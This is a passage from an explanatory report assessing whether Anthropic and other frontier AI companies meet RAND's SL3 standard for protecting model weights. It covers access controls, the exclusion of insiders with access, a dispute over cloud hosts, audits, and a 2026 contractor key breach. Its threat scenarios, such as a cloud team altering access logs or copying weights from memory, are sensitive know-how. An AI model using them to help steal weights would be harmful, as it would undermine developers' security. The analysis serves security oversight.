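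Nevo looked at companies' public commitments. Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event called for only SL2, which is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures, even for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Such plans set a minimum for future models, and a company's actual security may already be better, so DeepMind's plan is compatible with Dean's higher estimate for Google.

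These estimates mostly agree that the leading companies were around SL2, with Google possibly ahead. But none of them comes from checking a company against each measure on the SL3 list, and they may share some of the same informal sources. The best evidence that companies had not reached SL3 in 2024 is Nevo's statement about how many people had access, because it concerns a specific requirement and Nevo's team had interviewed senior staff at frontier companies.

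## Have AI companies reached SL3 since 2024?

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Like SL3, the standard is meant to stop criminal groups from stealing a model's weights, but it doesn't cover the insiders with the most access. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that defending against those insiders would require more security than it had achieved, so the company had probably not reached SL3 by then.

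ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale. The third level is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out, so it activated the standard as a precaution.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Employees' devices run only approved software (allowlisting), which blocks much ordinary malware.

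Anthropic called its egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems, "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. This implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025.

The table compares what Anthropic disclosed in 2024 and 2025 with some of the main SL3 measures.

| SL3 benchmark | Anthropic's disclosures | Comparison |
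|---|---|---|
| Two people approve every sensitive action, including all updates to security-relevant code | A second person approves access to the weights; some code changes need extra review | Partly matched |
| Even authorized users cannot read the weights directly | A 2024 plan for research tools that avoid direct access | Not disclosed |
| Strict limit on output from servers where researchers run their own code | Preliminary egress bandwidth controls, with no figure | Partly matched |
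| Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people on the more flexible routes | No numbers | Not disclosed |
| A few central storage locations, on machines that serve no other organization | Restricted storage locations; outside hosts must provide "logical separation" | Partly matched |
| Two independent security layers | Several kinds of defense, but no claim that any one would hold alone | Not disclosed |
| Outside red team with source code and employee credentials | Outside penetration testers, with no details of their access | Partly matched |
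| Screening every six months for people with sensitive access | A 2024 plan for an insider threat program, with no screening schedule | Not disclosed |
| Security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount | 5.2% of employees in "security and security-adjacent roles" | Matched, if the adjacent roles count |
| Decoys | Honeypots | Matched |

Anthropic may have the measures marked "not disclosed," since it described only some of its controls and has good reason to keep the details from thieves. But outsiders can't confirm several of the measures that matter most for SL3.

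The most important unknown is whether an approved employee can open and copy the weights file. The two-person rule makes it harder for one employee to get access, while RAND's permitted interfaces limit what that employee can do afterward. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, drew on RAND's then-unpublished report and called for indirect access through managed interfaces. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its specific requirements with broader goals so it could adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. This made the policy harder to compare with RAND's list.

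In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls protecting its model weights. Some go beyond what it had described in 2025. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks even if an attacker has a valid password. Anthropic still gave no figure for its bandwidth limits.

### Which attackers the standard covers

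Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before the activation. Its ASL-3 Security Standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, nor does it cover about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new zero-day attacks.

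For outsiders, this is close to OC3, the attacker category that SL3 addresses. The large difference, which appears in a footnote, concerns insiders. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to such systems or can request temporary access. The labels are confusing because they depend on access, not skill.

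| Attacker | SL3 | ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Organized cybercrime groups | Covered | Covered |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Covered | Excluded |
| Leading state programs that target the company | Not covered | Excluded |

RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. That person would very likely have access to systems that process the weights, or be able to request it, and so fall outside the scope of Anthropic's standard.

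Anthropic had widened this exclusion in the same update. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy changes that the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The main list of attackers stayed the same as in the October 2024 version (Anthropic, 2024). Until May 14, 2025, the policy therefore did not explicitly exclude a researcher with access who wanted to sell the weights to a criminal group.

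The timing suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet the earlier wording. Anthropic gave a different reason, which it repeats in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons risk it was worried about involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk.

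This argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because Anthropic could not undo the leak, whereas it might be able to fix a jailbreak. It is stronger if an insider sells a single copy to a buyer who keeps it private.

Anthropic still has some defense against the excluded employees, because the two-person rule applies to exactly the people who can request access. But the exclusion lets Anthropic satisfy its standard without showing that such defenses would work. When it announced the activation, Anthropic said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats".

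Anthropic kept the exclusion in its February 2026 Risk Report, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers requires security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". SL3 requires stopping employees with access, though not nation-states. This is the strongest public evidence that Anthropic had not reached SL3, although Anthropic was describing its own threat model, not grading itself on RAND's scale.

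### The dispute over cloud companies

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own, narrower standard. His argument concerns Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers run Anthropic's models for customers.

Habryka argued that Anthropic could not protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, as its policy promised. Each of the three cloud companies could have such a team. If a senior executive ordered the team to steal the weights, it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine, then copy the weights from memory.

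Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether these protections would hold if a cloud company's executives backed the theft. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change to the insider exclusion addressed the concern.

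Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy. Karnofsky understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorized access, as a US government definition of insider threats seemed to do. Habryka found this reading unnatural because the policy lists "internal employees" and deals with outside hosts separately. He had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, and thought Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

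Karnofsky disputed that number and did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. He believed the standard did protect against partner employees who could physically reach the machines but were not authorized to access the weights. This was his impression, and he had not seen all the details of how Anthropic checked its partners' security.

Whether Anthropic broke its policy therefore depends partly on the meaning of a word that the policy did not define clearly. Karnofsky said they would push for a clarification. It is harder to tell from public information whether Anthropic's protections would stop a host that controls the building and the hardware, because the company has not shown how they would do so. Clinton's reply is evidence that Anthropic considered the cloud environments, but it contains no details that outsiders can test.

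The two sides also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve it. Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had a capable team, but only about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic's written promise did not match its practice, but Habryka did not think the company's choice was especially reckless.

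Cloud hosting is a problem for SL3 too. Anthropic requires its hosts to keep systems logically separate, but software can do this on the kind of shared hardware that SL3 rules out. Even using dedicated machines would not fully resolve Habryka's objection, because SL3 does not require confidential computing to protect the weights in memory.

### What companies promise now

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to restrict a model that needed ASL-3 protections it could not provide. The company could use temporary measures that gave equal assurance, but it promised to delete the weights if those failed too.

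Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research center, explains the main change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that stopped alone could fall behind less careful ones.

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic says it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for its own models. For the whole industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, and it does not claim in the policy to have reached SL4.

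In the October 19, 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of major security improvements by July 1, 2027. It had just added goals for physical security at data centers because it was building more of its own. Owning data centers could make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies, but it would have to provide the guards and locks that those companies now supply.

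This schedule may be too slow by Anthropic's own estimate. The company recommends SL4 for systems that can automate the work of top research teams, and it thinks its own systems could plausibly do so as soon as early 2027, which might be before the deadline for the planned improvements.

Two experimental projects go further. In the first, Anthropic built prototype research environments to measure how much productivity it would lose by working on isolated networks, though the prototypes lacked matching physical security. In May it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The second project is a prototype that checks whether a server's answers came from a particular set of weights, which resembles the method Rinberg and colleagues proposed for catching hidden data.

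Other companies have also made commitments about weight theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 companies' policies covered weight security as of August 2025. It also found that nine policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, set capability thresholds, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These counts do not show which companies meet SL3, because a policy can require a level of security for future models that the company has not yet reached.

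*Closing the AI Security Gap* is more favorable, describing frontier companies' security in 2026 as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. That may be roughly accurate for their defenses against criminal groups, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement about insiders. On Anthropic's own security, that statement deserves more weight because the company runs those defenses and the statement is unflattering to it.

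According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later extended its statement to the whole industry, saying that no frontier developer could currently stop both sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with new zero-day attacks. This doesn't prove that every company falls short of SL3, since a company could stop the insiders but not the nation-state attackers.

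### What would verify a claim

Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design for its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds several general security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. These require an audit of the company's security program, but not a test of whether a criminal group or a dishonest researcher could steal the weights.

Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to such a test. It called for independent experts to check a sample of the controls in operation, and for regular tests by leading red teams. However, it required Anthropic to share the findings with its management, not with the public. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard.

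Version 3.4 adds more outside scrutiny. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers see nearly all of the report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and publish their conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Another review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its defenses work.

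Such reviews matter because the public reports leave out details that could change the conclusion. According to the blog commentary, the August report lists ten security controls but withholds caveats on six, without identifying which six. Readers can't tell whether the caveats are small exceptions or serious gaps in controls such as the bandwidth limits.

The most useful evidence on whether a company has reached SL3 would be a published account of a realistic test. It would need to state what access the testers had, how long they worked, whether they reached the weights and whether the security team noticed. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had completed a goal on "world-class internal red-teaming", but that work tested its filters for biological weapons requests, not the protection of its weights.

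Incidents provide some evidence about security in practice. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to the blog commentary's summary of the August report, the contractors did not reach any weights or customer data.

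*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what appears to be the same breach and calls it perhaps the most significant of several recent security lapses at Anthropic. It also mentions that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

Neither case was a theft of weights. The contractors could only send the model questions before Anthropic cut them off, so the April incident doesn't show whether the protections around the weights would stop a theft. The two-week delay is more worrying, because if Anthropic took as long to notice someone copying the weights, only a strict output limit would prevent a large loss.

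A lack of reported thefts would also be weak evidence of good security. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and one that does may prefer not to disclose it. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed unauthorized exfiltration of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A legal duty to report every such theft would make a lack of reports stronger evidence, although companies still couldn't report thefts they hadn't detected.
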